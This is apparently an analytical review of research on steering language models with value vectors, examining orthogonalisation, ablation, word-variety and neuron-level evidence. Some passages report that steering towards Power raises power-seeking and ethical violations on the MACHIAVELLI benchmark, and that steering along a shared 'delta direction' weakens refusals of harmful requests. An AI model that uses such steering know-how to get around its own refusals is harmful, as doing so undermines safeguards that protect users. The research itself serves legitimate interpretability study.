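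The MACHIAVELLI benchmark scores a model's choices in text-based adventure games for power-seeking and ethical violations. Compared with the unsteered model, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards Power increased power-seeking by 11.3 per cent with the prompted vector and 6.6 per cent with the default one, and increased violations by 12.3 and 9.0 per cent respectively. Steering towards Benevolence reduced power-seeking by about 3 per cent with either vector, and violations by 7.5 per cent with the prompted vector and 9.8 per cent with the default one. The prompted vector was stronger for Power but not for Benevolence. These changes are modest, but they are in the actions the model chooses rather than in how it describes itself on a questionnaire.

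Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one can't rule out that any large disturbance would have a similar effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) therefore also steers with random vectors of the same length as the persona vectors, and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the responses. Both controls had almost no effect on the traits, while the persona vectors had effects three to ten times larger. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the Power vector raised power-seeking and the Benevolence vector lowered it, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to do. Steering Llama with its orthogonalised default vectors also left free-form scores almost unchanged, so disturbing this model does not automatically raise them.

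### Does the prompted vector contain something extra?

On the Qwen2.5-7B questionnaire, the default vector keeps 27 per cent of its effect after orthogonalisation, and the prompted vector keeps 73 per cent. Han and colleagues infer that prompted vectors contain information that default vectors lack, and that this probably explains why prompted vectors steer more strongly.

At a given layer, orthogonalisation shortens both vectors by the same proportion, which depends only on the angle between them. Unequal shortening therefore can't explain this result. But the prompted vector might have been longer to begin with. The steering formula doesn't equalise lengths, so a longer vector changes the activations more at the same strength.

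Even if the two vectors had equal lengths, the asymmetry could arise if both worked through a single direction. Suppose that activations have three entries and only the first affects how strongly the model expresses Security. The default vector is (1, 1.6, 0) and the prompted vector is (1, 0, 0.6), so both have the same effect. Removing the prompted vector's projection onto the default vector leaves (0.72, −0.45, 0.6), which has 72 per cent of the original effect. Removing the default vector's projection onto the prompted vector leaves (0.26, 1.6, −0.44), which has 26 per cent.

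These percentages are almost the same as Qwen's, even though the prompted vector in the example has no effective content that the default vector lacks. The prompted vector keeps most of its effect because so much of the default vector is irrelevant that projecting it out removes little of the effective content.

Real default vectors may well contain more irrelevant material than prompted ones. Without a value instruction, whether an answer expresses Achievement depends heavily on the question. In Han and colleagues' examples, the answer that expresses it is about salaries, and the one that doesn't is about self-worth. The difference between two such answers reflects their topics as well as the value. An instruction to value Achievement can bring the value into answers on many more topics, which should weaken the link between topic and value. Han and colleagues average over 26,334 questions,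 which reduces random error but doesn't remove a systematic difference in topics. Researchers could test this explanation by extracting both vectors from pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the value and one not.

In free-form answers from Qwen2.5-7B, both orthogonalised vectors keep about half of their effect. In English and Chinese, the asymmetry reverses. The orthogonalised default vector keeps 55 per cent of its effect in English and 74 per cent in Chinese, while the prompted one keeps 46 and 25 per cent. These results are hard to explain with a single effective direction whose effect is proportional to strength, because each orthogonalised vector would then keep the same share of its effect in every format.

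The rating format may explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues extracted the prompted vectors using five system-prompt templates, two of which contain rating scales. One describes a person for whom the value scores 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. The other contains a multiple-choice question about whether the model prioritises the value, answered "Strongly agree". A prompted vector might therefore include a tendency to endorse questionnaire items, which would raise ratings more than it changes free text. This tendency is probably limited, because the answers that express the value and those that don't both come from prompts of this kind, and subtracting the averages cancels whatever the prompts add equally to both groups.

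A related experiment shows how far steering can depend on format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. The letter C, for example, stood for "expected" during extraction. They then reassigned the letters but kept the same steering vector. If the vector represented the meaning "expected", it should have favoured whichever letter now had that meaning.

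After the letters were reassigned to different meanings, steering still mostly favoured the old letter. Under the original assignment, steering moved the model's preference by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. After reassignment, the effect on the old letters was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A component with only 15.4 per cent of the steering vector's squared length accounted for 96.3 per cent of the effect on the letters. The four models included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

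This problem is less likely to affect value vectors. Han and colleagues extracted them from ordinary answers without lettered options and applied them in middle layers, whereas the letter effect appeared mainly in later ones. When Gao and colleagues steered middle layers on a different dataset of moral judgements, the vectors' effects depended more on the meaning of the answers than on their letters. The letter effect is still a good reason not to treat a higher questionnaire score as evidence of a stronger value.

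In Llama-3.1-8B, the asymmetry also appears in free-form answers, so the rating format can't explain all of it. At strength 2, the orthogonalised prompted vector keeps about 43 per cent of its effect on these answers, and the orthogonalised default vector only about 6 per cent. At strength 4, the figures are 79 and 1 per cent. Almost all of the default vector's effect on these answers therefore comes from its component along the prompted vector. This is evidence against largely separate mechanisms, since both vectors would then keep most of their effect.

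The Llama results are consistent with the prompted vector containing the default vector's effective content plus something more. They are also consistent with both vectors estimating a single effective direction, with the default vector estimating it less precisely. Steering with orthogonalised vectors can't easily distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the prompted vector will keep more of its effect than the default vector.

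Steering with the orthogonalised prompted vector for Security could show how much the rating format contributes, if ratings are also measured for the other nine values and for items unrelated to values. If all these ratings rise too, the vector increases agreement in general. If ratings of Security and neighbouring values rise while those of Stimulation and Self-Direction fall, the vector carries information about values.

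### Where the results weaken

Steering results can change a great deal with strength. On the questionnaire, Llama's prompted vectors raise scores by an average of 1.40 at strength 2 but only 0.27 at strength 4, where scores fall by 1.71 in Chinese and 1.10 in Korean. The orthogonalised prompted vectors raise scores by 1.41 at strength 4, about five times as much as the intact ones. This gap is more likely due to damage from the intact vectors than to a difference in how much of the value the vectors contain. The intact vectors are longer and may push the activations too far for the model to complete the questionnaire properly, though they still work at strength 4 in free-form answers. A fair comparison would match the lengths of the vectors and report results over a range of strengths.

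In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, steering often fails. At strength 2, the default and prompted vectors raise questionnaire scores in English by 0.80 and 0.65, but both lower them by about 1.6 in Korean. The average changes over the five languages are −0.25 and −0.18 at strength 2, and −0.42 and −0.82 at strength 4. The best layers for this model are spread from the first to the last, which suggests that the search did not find a stable place to intervene.

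*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. A steering vector is an average of many activation differences, and it works better when those differences point in similar directions. When they don't, adding one fixed vector poorly approximates the change required for each answer. Small models may represent values less consistently, but the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B don't test this.

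Han and colleagues also tested four further models on the questionnaire.

| Model | Default | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +0.66 | +1.07 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | +0.90 | +1.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.12 | +1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.77 | +0.87 |

The average gain is larger for prompted vectors in every model, but the advantage is small in the two Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-14B, the default vectors do better in three of the five languages. In Qwen3-8B, the prompted vectors lower Korean scores by 0.96. These figures cover only the intact vectors and the rating format, so they don't show whether the asymmetry between orthogonalised vectors also occurs in these models.

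The effects also vary between values. Han and colleagues attribute part of this variation to a ceiling effect, in which models that already score highly on Benevolence have little room to score higher. In the team leader's dilemma, for instance, the unsteered answer already recommends flexible hours and a lighter workload for the team member. Across their models, the score before steering correlates with the gain from steering at −0.66 for default vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones.

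These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The gain is the steered score minus the unsteered one, so a high unsteered score automatically makes the gain smaller. Even if the two scores were unrelated, with the same spread, the unsteered score and the gain would have a correlation of about −0.71. However, a six-point scale does have a ceiling, and the steered scores come close to it. At strength 5, Qwen2.5-7B's average score reaches 5.76 with prompted vectors and 5.35 with default ones. The ceiling could therefore hide part of the intact vectors' effect, making the orthogonalised vectors seem to keep a larger share of it than they do.

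The dilemma results depend on a language model's judgement. When Han and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three other judge models, agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 for default and 0.43 for prompted steering. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The overall trends held across judges, but small differences between the vectors deserve little weight. The published judging prompt also lists the unsteered answer first and the steered answer second, so a judge biased toward the second answer would inflate every win rate.

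### From sufficient to actually used

Successful steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change an answer, but not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) demonstrates the difference with two simple tasks, converting present-tense verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish in a Llama model.

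Shih and colleagues first gave the models examples with mismatched answers, such as *dog* paired with the Spanish for "cat", so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding steering vectors restored the correct behaviour, but the vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations with correct and with mismatched examples. When scaled down to the length of that difference, the vectors had little effect. Inserting the activation from a correct run at the same layer also did almost nothing. The steering had produced the right answers without recreating the activation that normally accompanies them.

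Value steering is less extreme. At strength 4, the push is four times the average difference between answers that do and don't express the value. Han and colleagues report that effects grow in proportion to strength, so strength 1 should also have some effect. But an effect at strength 1 would not establish that the model normally uses the direction, because a push of that size can also work through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary answers.

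Removing the direction is a more direct test. If **u** is the value vector scaled to length 1, the intervention is

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **u**)**u**

The term in brackets measures how far the current activation extends along the direction. Subtracting that amount removes this component and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. If the model uses the direction to express the value, the value should now appear less often. Steering with a negative strength instead subtracts a fixed amount. *BACH-V* (2026) finds that turning a value direction down makes models less likely to judge a text relevant to that value, but subtracting a fixed amount can push a model away from a value even if it was not using the direction before.

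Steering with a direction and removing it can give very different results. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found that steering the attention output of one layer strongly affected a model's choices between options associated with pleasure and pain. But removing the pleasure–pain direction from that output left the model's preference unchanged. At that location, the direction was sufficient to influence the choice but not necessary for it.

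Other experiments have found directions that models do seem to use. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examines Qwen2.5 models in which narrow fine-tuning caused broadly harmful behaviour. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing a "misalignment persona" direction reduced harmful answers from about 21 to about 10 per cent, while removing a random direction left them near 22 per cent. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran a similar test on two halves of its data for a response pattern it calls derailing. Removing the direction reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but hardly affected the number of derailments. Some of the behaviour remained in both studies, so other components must contribute to it.

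The evidence for moral values is less settled. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) removed directions for six moral foundations (broad categories of moral concern) from the model OLMo-2 7B. Removing a foundation's direction damaged continuations about that foundation more than those about the others, and the difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. The paper calls these results preliminary because they lack a random-direction control. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), only removing a morality direction gave no reliable result. Subtracting twice the component, which reverses it, did weaken the match between the model's moral ratings and human ones. This is closer to steering than to removal, because it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

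Removing part of a model can also damage more than the value under study. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) searched 14 models for attention heads that carry moral content. When the prompt asked for no judgement, the selected heads carried about five times as much of the effect as random heads on moral examples, but also about four times as much on purely descriptive ones. Researchers who remove a supposed value direction should therefore also test the model on similar material that does not involve the value.

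The most informative experiment would remove the default and prompted value vectors in turn from the same model, and test it with and without a value instruction. If default and prompted expression share one mechanism, removing either vector should weaken both. If prompting adds a separate part to a common core, removing the shared direction should weaken both, while removing the orthogonalised prompted vector should mainly weaken prompted expression. If the mechanisms are largely separate, removing the default vector should leave prompted expression mostly intact. No such experiment seems to have been published for Schwartz values. A related project, *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), aims to make a persona hard to elicit even when a system prompt explicitly requests it. Measuring default behaviour before and after that change would provide part of the comparison.

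Patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, could test more precisely how a prompted value affects answers. Researchers would run the same question with and without "You value Security", using the same answer text in both runs so that the token positions match. They would then reset only the prompted run's component along the default vector to its level in the unprompted run, leaving the instruction in place. If the probability of cautious continuations drops to its unprompted level, the instruction works through the direction that also carries the default value. If the probability remains high, the instruction must affect the answer in another way.

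## Evidence from side effects: word variety and instruction following

Steering a model towards a value can also change how repetitive its answers are and how closely it follows unrelated instructions. Han and colleagues conclude from these side effects that the part found only in default vectors makes wording more varied, and that the part found only in prompted vectors makes models comply with instructions. Their data show a modest difference in variety, though its cause is unclear, and give weaker support for a general compliance mechanism.

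### How varied the answers are

Han and colleagues measure variety in several ways. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words in a set of answers, divided by the total number of pairs. "Save money and save money" contains four pairs, three of them different, so it scores 0.75. Longer texts tend to score lower because common pairs recur, so Han and colleagues also report a version adjusted for length. Distinct-3 is the same measure for runs of three words.

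Entropy measures how evenly a text uses its different word pairs. It is low if a few pairs make up most of the text, and each additional bit is equivalent to doubling the number of equally common pairs. Embedding variation measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a vector, and embedding variation is the average squared distance of these vectors from their mean. Two answers that give the same advice in different words keep Distinct-2 high but add little to embedding variation.

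The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steered while it answered the English dilemmas.

| Vector | Distinct-2 | Entropy of word pairs | Embedding variation | Frequent words for Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.362 | 12.74 | 0.563 | work, project, high |
| Prompted | 0.342 | 12.19 | 0.549 | achievement, growth, goals |
| Default, orthogonalised | 0.402 | 13.13 | 0.568 | provide, consider, term |
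| Prompted, orthogonalised | 0.203 | 12.46 | 0.555 | achieve, excellence, goal |

The two intact vectors differ only slightly on Distinct-2. About 36 of every 100 word pairs are distinct with the default vector, and about 34 with the prompted one. The gap recurs in other models and is often larger. Distinct-2 was 0.371 with the default vector and 0.319 with the prompted one in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.430 and 0.357 in Gemma2-9B, and 0.271 and 0.169 in Qwen3-8B.

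Value prompts also narrow a model's wording without any steering. Unsteered answers from Qwen2.5-7B had a Distinct-2 of 0.439 without a value prompt and 0.418 with one. The length-adjusted scores for the same answers were 0.887 and 0.313. This much larger gap is hard to believe because the answers had almost the same average length, so the adjustment should have changed both scores by about the same proportion.

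Orthogonalising the prompted vector lowers Distinct-2 in only one of the three main models, so the table's score of 0.203 for that vector is not strong evidence that whatever prompting adds makes a model repeat itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, the drop appears in all five languages. But in Llama, orthogonalising raises the English score from 0.319 to 0.369, almost the same as the default vector's, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the score rises from 0.342 to 0.396. If the prompted-specific part narrowed wording in general, isolating it should have lowered the score in those models too. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the orthogonalised prompted vector gives slightly higher entropy and embedding variation than the intact one.

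It is also unclear whether the default-specific part promotes variety, as Han and colleagues say, or only reduces it less. Their comparison of steered answers doesn't include unsteered ones. The unsteered scores above can't fill this gap. Their entropies are four to five bits higher, which suggests that they come from a much larger sample of text, and Distinct-2 depends on sample size. The orthogonalised default vector is also shorter than the intact one, so steering with it should change the model's usual wording less.

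### Which words the vectors favour

Han and colleagues project a vector onto the vocabulary to find out which words it makes more likely. They normalise the vector and multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to convert its final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector promotes. They project vectors from the last layer but steer in the middle layers, so the projection describes the steering vectors only indirectly.

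For Achievement, the default vector promotes fairly general words, such as "data", "development", "work" and "project", while the prompted vector promotes "success", "excellence", "goals" and "achievements". The contrast is sharper after orthogonalisation. The default vector then promotes "features", "information" and "popular", while the prompted vector promotes "Achievement", "accomplishments" and "milestones", along with Russian and Chinese words for achievement.

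Such foreign words make up about 20 per cent of the top 25 tokens for orthogonalised prompted vectors, compared with 5 per cent for intact prompted vectors and 2 per cent for default ones. Prompted expression may add a tendency to copy words from the prompt, but copying "Achievement" from an English prompt would not directly promote its Chinese translation. It could do so as a side effect, since words with similar meanings may have similar output weights. Either way, what remains of the prompted vector is clearly closely related to the particular value, so it can't be only a general push towards compliance.

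The contrast between default and prompted vectors is unusually clear for Achievement. But the default vector for Benevolence promotes "kindness", "compassionate" and "empathy", and the one for Tradition promotes "traditions", "heritage" and "ancient". These words are about as closely tied to their values as the words the prompted vectors promote.

Orthogonalisation itself also produces part of the contrast. Suppose that vectors affect only two words, "security" and "support", and that the prompted vector is (3, 1) and the default vector is (1, 2), so both promote both words. Removing the default vector's projection onto the prompted one leaves (−0.5, 1.5), which suppresses "security". Similarly, the real orthogonalised default vectors for Security, Conformity and Stimulation each have the value's own name among their 25 most suppressed tokens. Steering with a vector that suppresses this name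 might well make the wording more varied, but the intact default vector doesn't suppress it.

Han and colleagues also calculate how widely each vector spreads probability over the vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average is 0.313 for default vectors and 0.141 for prompted ones. In four other models, the averages are 0.22 for default vectors and 0.14 for prompted ones, and orthogonalising the default vectors raises their average to 0.34. Han and colleagues interpret the higher figures as a sign of broader associations with the value.

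Random error in a vector could have the same effect, since a vector that points partly in a meaningless direction will promote unrelated tokens. The top tokens for the orthogonalised default Hedonism vector include code fragments, the French word for "old" and the computing abbreviation "RTOS". Default vectors are probably less precise than prompted ones because they also reflect the topics of the questions, so some of their apparent breadth may be imprecision.

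### Three checks on the variety claim

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B at three temperatures, and the gap almost disappeared. At temperature 0.3, the length-adjusted Distinct-2 was 0.370 for default and 0.372 for prompted expression. At temperature 1.0, the scores were 0.432 and 0.434, and embedding variation was identical. Entropy remained higher for default expression, but only by about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.55 in the main experiment. These gaps are equivalent to about 3 per cent and almost 50 per cent more equally common word pairs, respectively. The entropy gap therefore kept its direction but not its size, although Han and colleagues describe the advantage of default expression as robust to these settings.

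In a second check, Han and colleagues tested whether prompted answers are repetitive because the prompt supplies the words. They rewrote items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire as instructions that describe a value without naming it. The Achievement instruction describes someone who seeks out difficult tasks and enjoys accomplishments that impress others. They then extracted new vectors and compared them with vectors from prompts that name the value.

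| Measure | Default | Prompt describes the value | Prompt names the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.346 | 0.348 | 0.280 |
| Distinct-2, adjusted for length | 0.422 | 0.400 | 0.322 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 8.68 | 8.48 | 8.16 |
| Spread over the vocabulary | 0.313 | 0.159 | 0.141 |

Leaving the value's name out of the prompt closes the whole gap in Distinct-2 (about 78 per cent of it after adjusting for length) and about 61 per cent of the gap in entropy. Han and colleagues call this a slight recovery, which seems too modest, since most of the repetition in this experiment came from the wording of the prompts. Prompts that name the value also score 0.280 here, well below the 0.342 in the main results, perhaps because the example prompt in this experiment adds related words such as "success" and "ambition".

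The spread over the vocabulary rises only from 0.141 to 0.159. Vectors from prompts that describe a value still concentrate on a small set of tokens, even though the answers they produce are nearly as varied as those from default vectors. The projection is therefore a poor guide to how repetitive the answers will be. Another of Han and colleagues' results agrees with this. The overlap between the 50 tokens that a vector promotes most and the 50 most frequent words in the steered answers was 11 per cent for prompted vectors and 2 per cent for default ones.

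A concentrated vocabulary can have causes other than instruction following. A model can infer from the description that the prompt is about achievement, and any precise vector for achievement should make words about achievement more likely.

For the third check, Han and colleagues amplified individual neurons instead of adding vectors. They classed a neuron as shared if its output weights point along the direction common to both vectors, and as default-specific or prompted-specific if they point towards that side. If the prompted-specific part of the mechanism narrows wording, amplifying its neurons should reduce variety. In Qwen2.5-7B, English answers had a Distinct-2 of 0.440 with prompted-specific neurons amplified, 0.426 with default-specific ones and 0.392 with shared ones. In Llama, the figures were 0.376 for prompted-specific neurons and 0.375 for default-specific ones. Amplifying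 neurons therefore did not reproduce the difference in variety between the two vectors.

Together, the checks suggest that prompts narrow wording mainly by focusing answers on one subject and supplying words for it. Other kinds of instruction may also narrow wording. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) gave Mistral and Llama models the same questions with and without a sentence telling them to reason step by step. A simple classifier could tell the two conditions apart from the models' activations. The paper suggests that the sentence narrows the range of likely outputs, since many answers then open with similar phrases. That sentence has nothing to do with values, so a loss of variety need not reveal anything about how models represent values.

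Word variety is also weak evidence for separate mechanisms because a single mechanism could produce the same difference. If a prompt activates the same direction more strongly than a question alone does, the prompted answers will focus more on the value and repeat its vocabulary. A fairer test would adjust the steering strengths until both vectors raise value expression by the same amount before comparing the wording.

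### The delta direction

If prompting adds something general, the difference between the prompted and default vectors should be similar for all ten values. Han and colleagues averaged these ten differences to get the delta direction.

Pairs of differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the ten differences have a lot in common. The delta direction accounts for between 48 and 68 per cent of the variance among them.

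A simple model makes the figure of 0.476 easier to interpret. Suppose that each difference is the sum of two perpendicular parts,

**d**<sub>*s*</sub> = **g** + **r**<sub>*s*</sub>

where **g** is the same for every value and **r**<sub>*s*</sub> belongs to value *s* alone. If the ten specific parts are perpendicular to one another and have the same length, the cosine similarity between any two differences is

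|**g**|² / (|**g**|² + |**r**|²)

This is the share of each difference's squared length that comes from the common part. A share of 0.476 means that about half of what prompting adds is common to all ten values, and the rest is specific to each value or due to estimation error. The value-specific part is consistent with the vocabulary projections, in which orthogonalised prompted vectors still promote the names of their values.

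This result is among the better evidence that default and prompted values share a representation and that prompting adds something general to it. But the similarity doesn't show what the common part does. Han and colleagues propose that this part makes models comply with system prompts. They tested this by steering along the delta direction in tasks unrelated to Schwartz values.

### Tests on instructions unrelated to values

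In one task, the model translates English sentences that leave a person's gender open into Spanish or French, with an instruction to give the person a particular gender. The score is the share of translations with the requested grammatical gender. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 40 per cent without steering to 41 per cent at strength 4 and 45 per cent at strength 8. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 46, 45 and 52 per cent.

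These gains are small, and Han and colleagues report neither error margins nor a comparison with a random vector for this task. The unsteered scores are also surprisingly low. If the requests were evenly split between men and women and every translation marked gender, a model that ignored the instruction and guessed would score about 50 per cent. Many translations must therefore have used the wrong gender or failed to mark it clearly. A higher score might mean that the model followed the instruction more closely, or only that it marked gender more often.

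The other task was IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword, staying within a length limit or avoiding commas. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed without steering and with steering at strength 8.

| Model | Keywords | Length | Format | Punctuation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 → 16 | 36 → 27 | 53 → 37 | 82 → 38 | 30 → 15 |
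| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 → 13 | 30 → 23 | 45 → 12 | 21 → 35 | 21 → 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 23 | 33 → 35 | 47 → 46 | 23 → 21 | 29 → 30 |

Overall accuracy roughly halved in two of the three models. Han and colleagues think the results were mixed because steering helps with tasks a model can already do, such as marking gender, but adds little where the model lacks the ability, as with strict JSON formatting.

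The table doesn't fit this explanation well. Llama's accuracy fell most in punctuation, its best category at 82 per cent. Qwen2.5-1.5B also lost most in its best category, format, and improved only in punctuation, where it had started at 21 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B's gains came in keywords and length, two categories where it had followed a third of the instructions or fewer.

Strong steering may have damaged the two models that got worse. Llama's questionnaire scores already worsened in some languages when its prompted value vectors were applied at strength 4. If steering did damage the models, the IFEval results can't show whether weaker steering along the delta direction would improve compliance, or support a general compliance mechanism.

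Two other studies suggest better ways to separate skill from compliance. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model the same input with a standard instruction and with one that asks for something other than the normal answer. If the model still gives the normal answer to the second instruction, it has the skill but has ignored the instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) scores whether an answer is the type the instruction asks for, even if the answer is wrong. If the delta direction controls compliance, steering along it should improve both measures, including on questions the model can't answer correctly.

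*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) shows that random vectors are an important control here. Zeng studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, and tried to steer it towards following the system prompt. In one test, the system prompt required fewer than 5 words about the capital of China, while the user asked for more than 30. Another test swapped the two requirements.

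The answers got shorter in both tests as the steering strength increased. Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction. A simpler explanation is that the vector shortens answers, and shorter answers happen to satisfy one of the two requests in each test. A random vector of the same length also shortened the answers in the first test, and *Who is In Charge?* reports that random steering increased compliance. Small gains like those in the translation task could therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any direction.

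### Three readings of the delta direction

Steering along the delta direction also weakened models' refusals of harmful requests, even in a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning. Han and colleagues interpret this as evidence for a general compliance mechanism, though they mention the direction might work by weakening refusal. It could also result from how they extracted the vectors.

Recent work on instruction following makes the general mechanism less plausible. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) studied nine tasks in three instruction-tuned models using probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations. If models had one mechanism for complying with instructions, a probe trained on one task should also work on the others, but the probes transferred poorly, and mostly between tasks that need similar skills. When Rocchetti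 and Ferrara disabled parts of the models, they found only a few dependencies between tasks, and these often ran in one direction. They conclude that models coordinate many separate abilities when they follow instructions.

Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on prompts with up to 20 constraints and found that compliance varied with the type, number and position of the constraints. Zeng's study found no single direction even for the choice between two conflicting instructions. Probes that predicted whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user pointed in a very different direction from probes for other conflicts, such as those between a chief executive and an intern. Zeng used one of the models that Han and colleagues steered.

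These findings are compatible with a common direction for the ten value prompts. All ten prompts instruct the model to answer as someone who holds a certain value, so they should form one of the clusters of similar skills that Rocchetti and Ferrara describe. A direction that helps a model adopt a value wouldn't have to help it follow unrelated instructions, such as avoiding commas. This narrower version of the compliance reading fits the IFEval results much better than a general one.

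Weakened refusal explains the change in refusals most directly, but it is hard to see why it would affect gender in translations, or why the prompts for Security and Conformity would weaken refusal as much as those for Hedonism. A change of persona might explain more. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the default Assistant character corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that some prompts move a model away from the Assistant end of it. Value prompts assign a model a particular persona. If all ten prompts move the model away from the Assistant, their effects would share a direction. Refusing harmful requests and paying careful attention to formatting are both part of the Assistant's character, so they could weaken together.

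The persona explanation is speculative but easy to test. Researchers could measure the cosine similarity of the delta direction with the Assistant axis and with a refusal direction. They could then remove the component along each from the delta direction and check whether the remainder still has any effect.

Prompt-based vectors also contain more than a departure from the default. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) steered models with vectors for occupational roles. In a Qwen model, the answers moved towards the particular role as well as changing in style. The effect was weak in Llama, and indistinguishable from zero at two of the three temperatures. When a model already had the role prompt, adding a little of the role vector made it express the role 5 to 8 percentage points more often. This agrees with the finding that about half of each difference between prompted and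 default vectors is not shared by all values.

On the extraction reading, the prompted vectors pick up instruction following because they compare answers that express a value with answers that don't. Every prompted answer had a value instruction, so this also compares answers in which the model followed its instruction with answers in which it didn't. The prompted vector for any value will therefore include whatever distinguishes following such instructions from not following them. Default answers had no such instruction, so default vectors lack this component, and subtracting them from the prompted vectors doesn't remove it.

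On this account, the vectors do have a common part, but it need not be a mechanism that causes compliance. Models may follow a value instruction more often when a question asks for personal advice than when it asks for a fact, so the vectors would partly encode the type of question. If the model refused some of the questions, most of those refusals would count as not expressing the value. Every prompted vector would then point away from refusal, and steering along the delta direction would weaken refusals for that reason alone.

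*Representations in Motion* (2026) offers some evidence that the changes instructions cause in a model's activations are related to following those instructions. It tracks how instructions, such as one to lie, rotate the activations from layer to layer. This rotation pattern was weaker in models that followed the instruction less reliably. If it came only from having extra words in the prompt, it should have been about equally strong in all the models. However, the comparison covers only a few models, which also differ in other ways.

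The narrower compliance reading and the extraction reading are the most plausible, and both could be partly right. To separate them, researchers could again compare answers to the same question, this time using the same value instruction throughout and contrasting the answers that follow it with those that don't. They could do the same for instructions about format or language. If all the resulting directions resemble the delta direction, there is a general compliance component after all. If only the directions from value and role instructions resemble it, prompting adds something specific to taking on a character.

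## Evidence from components: neurons and attention heads

Different neurons can produce similar vectors, so Han and colleagues also tried to trace the value vectors back to individual MLP neurons. They classified more neurons as shared than as specific to default or prompted expression. But their method examines what each neuron writes to the residual stream, not when it fires, so it can't show that the same neurons are active in both conditions. It also leaves out attention heads, where default and prompted expression are most likely to differ because only heads can carry information from the instruction to the answer.

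### How neurons add up to a value vector

An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

Δ**x** = *m*<sub>1</sub>**w**<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>**w**<sub>2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>*n*</sub>**w**<sub>*n*</sub>

Here **w**<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the neuron's output weights, which stay the same after training, and *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is how strongly the neuron fires at the current token. A value vector is a difference between two averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each neuron's contribution to a value vector is therefore exactly

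Δ*m*<sub>*i*</sub> **w**<sub>*i*</sub>

where Δ*m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the neuron's average firing in answers that express the value minus its average firing in answers that don't. Adding up these terms for all neurons below the chosen point in the network, along with similar terms for attention heads and for the initial token vectors, gives the whole value vector.

To contribute, a neuron must therefore fire differently when the answer expresses the value, and its output weights must point at least partly along the value vector. Han and colleagues select neurons only by the second condition.

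For each value, the default and prompted vectors define a plane. Han and colleagues project every neuron's output weights onto this plane and keep the 15 per cent of neurons with the longest projections. They then compare each projection with two perpendicular axes. The shared axis is the dominant direction of the two vectors, and the contrast axis is the direction along which they differ. A neuron counts as shared if its projection lies within 30 degrees of the shared axis. It counts as default-specific if its projection lies within 30 degrees of one end of the contrast axis, and as prompted-specific if it lies within 30 degrees of the other end.

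Many of the selected neurons fit none of these groups. Shared neurons lie within 30 degrees of the positive direction of the shared axis, while default-specific and prompted-specific neurons lie within 30 degrees of their respective ends of the contrast axis. Neurons between the shared group and either specific group have no label because they mix the shared direction with a specific one. The other unlabeled neurons lie between the two specific groups on the opposite side of the plane, where neurons write against the shared axis. Together, these unlabeled regions cover half the plane.

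### What the counts show

Han and colleagues repeated the classification in Qwen2.5-7B with filters of 1, 15 and 30 per cent and angles of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. The number of shared neurons ranged from 5,663 to 36,929, and shared neurons always outnumbered those specific to either condition. These totals don't show how many shared neurons a single value has. The 1 per cent filter keeps only about 5,300 of the model's roughly 530,000 MLP neurons per value, so the count of 5,663 must cover more than one value.

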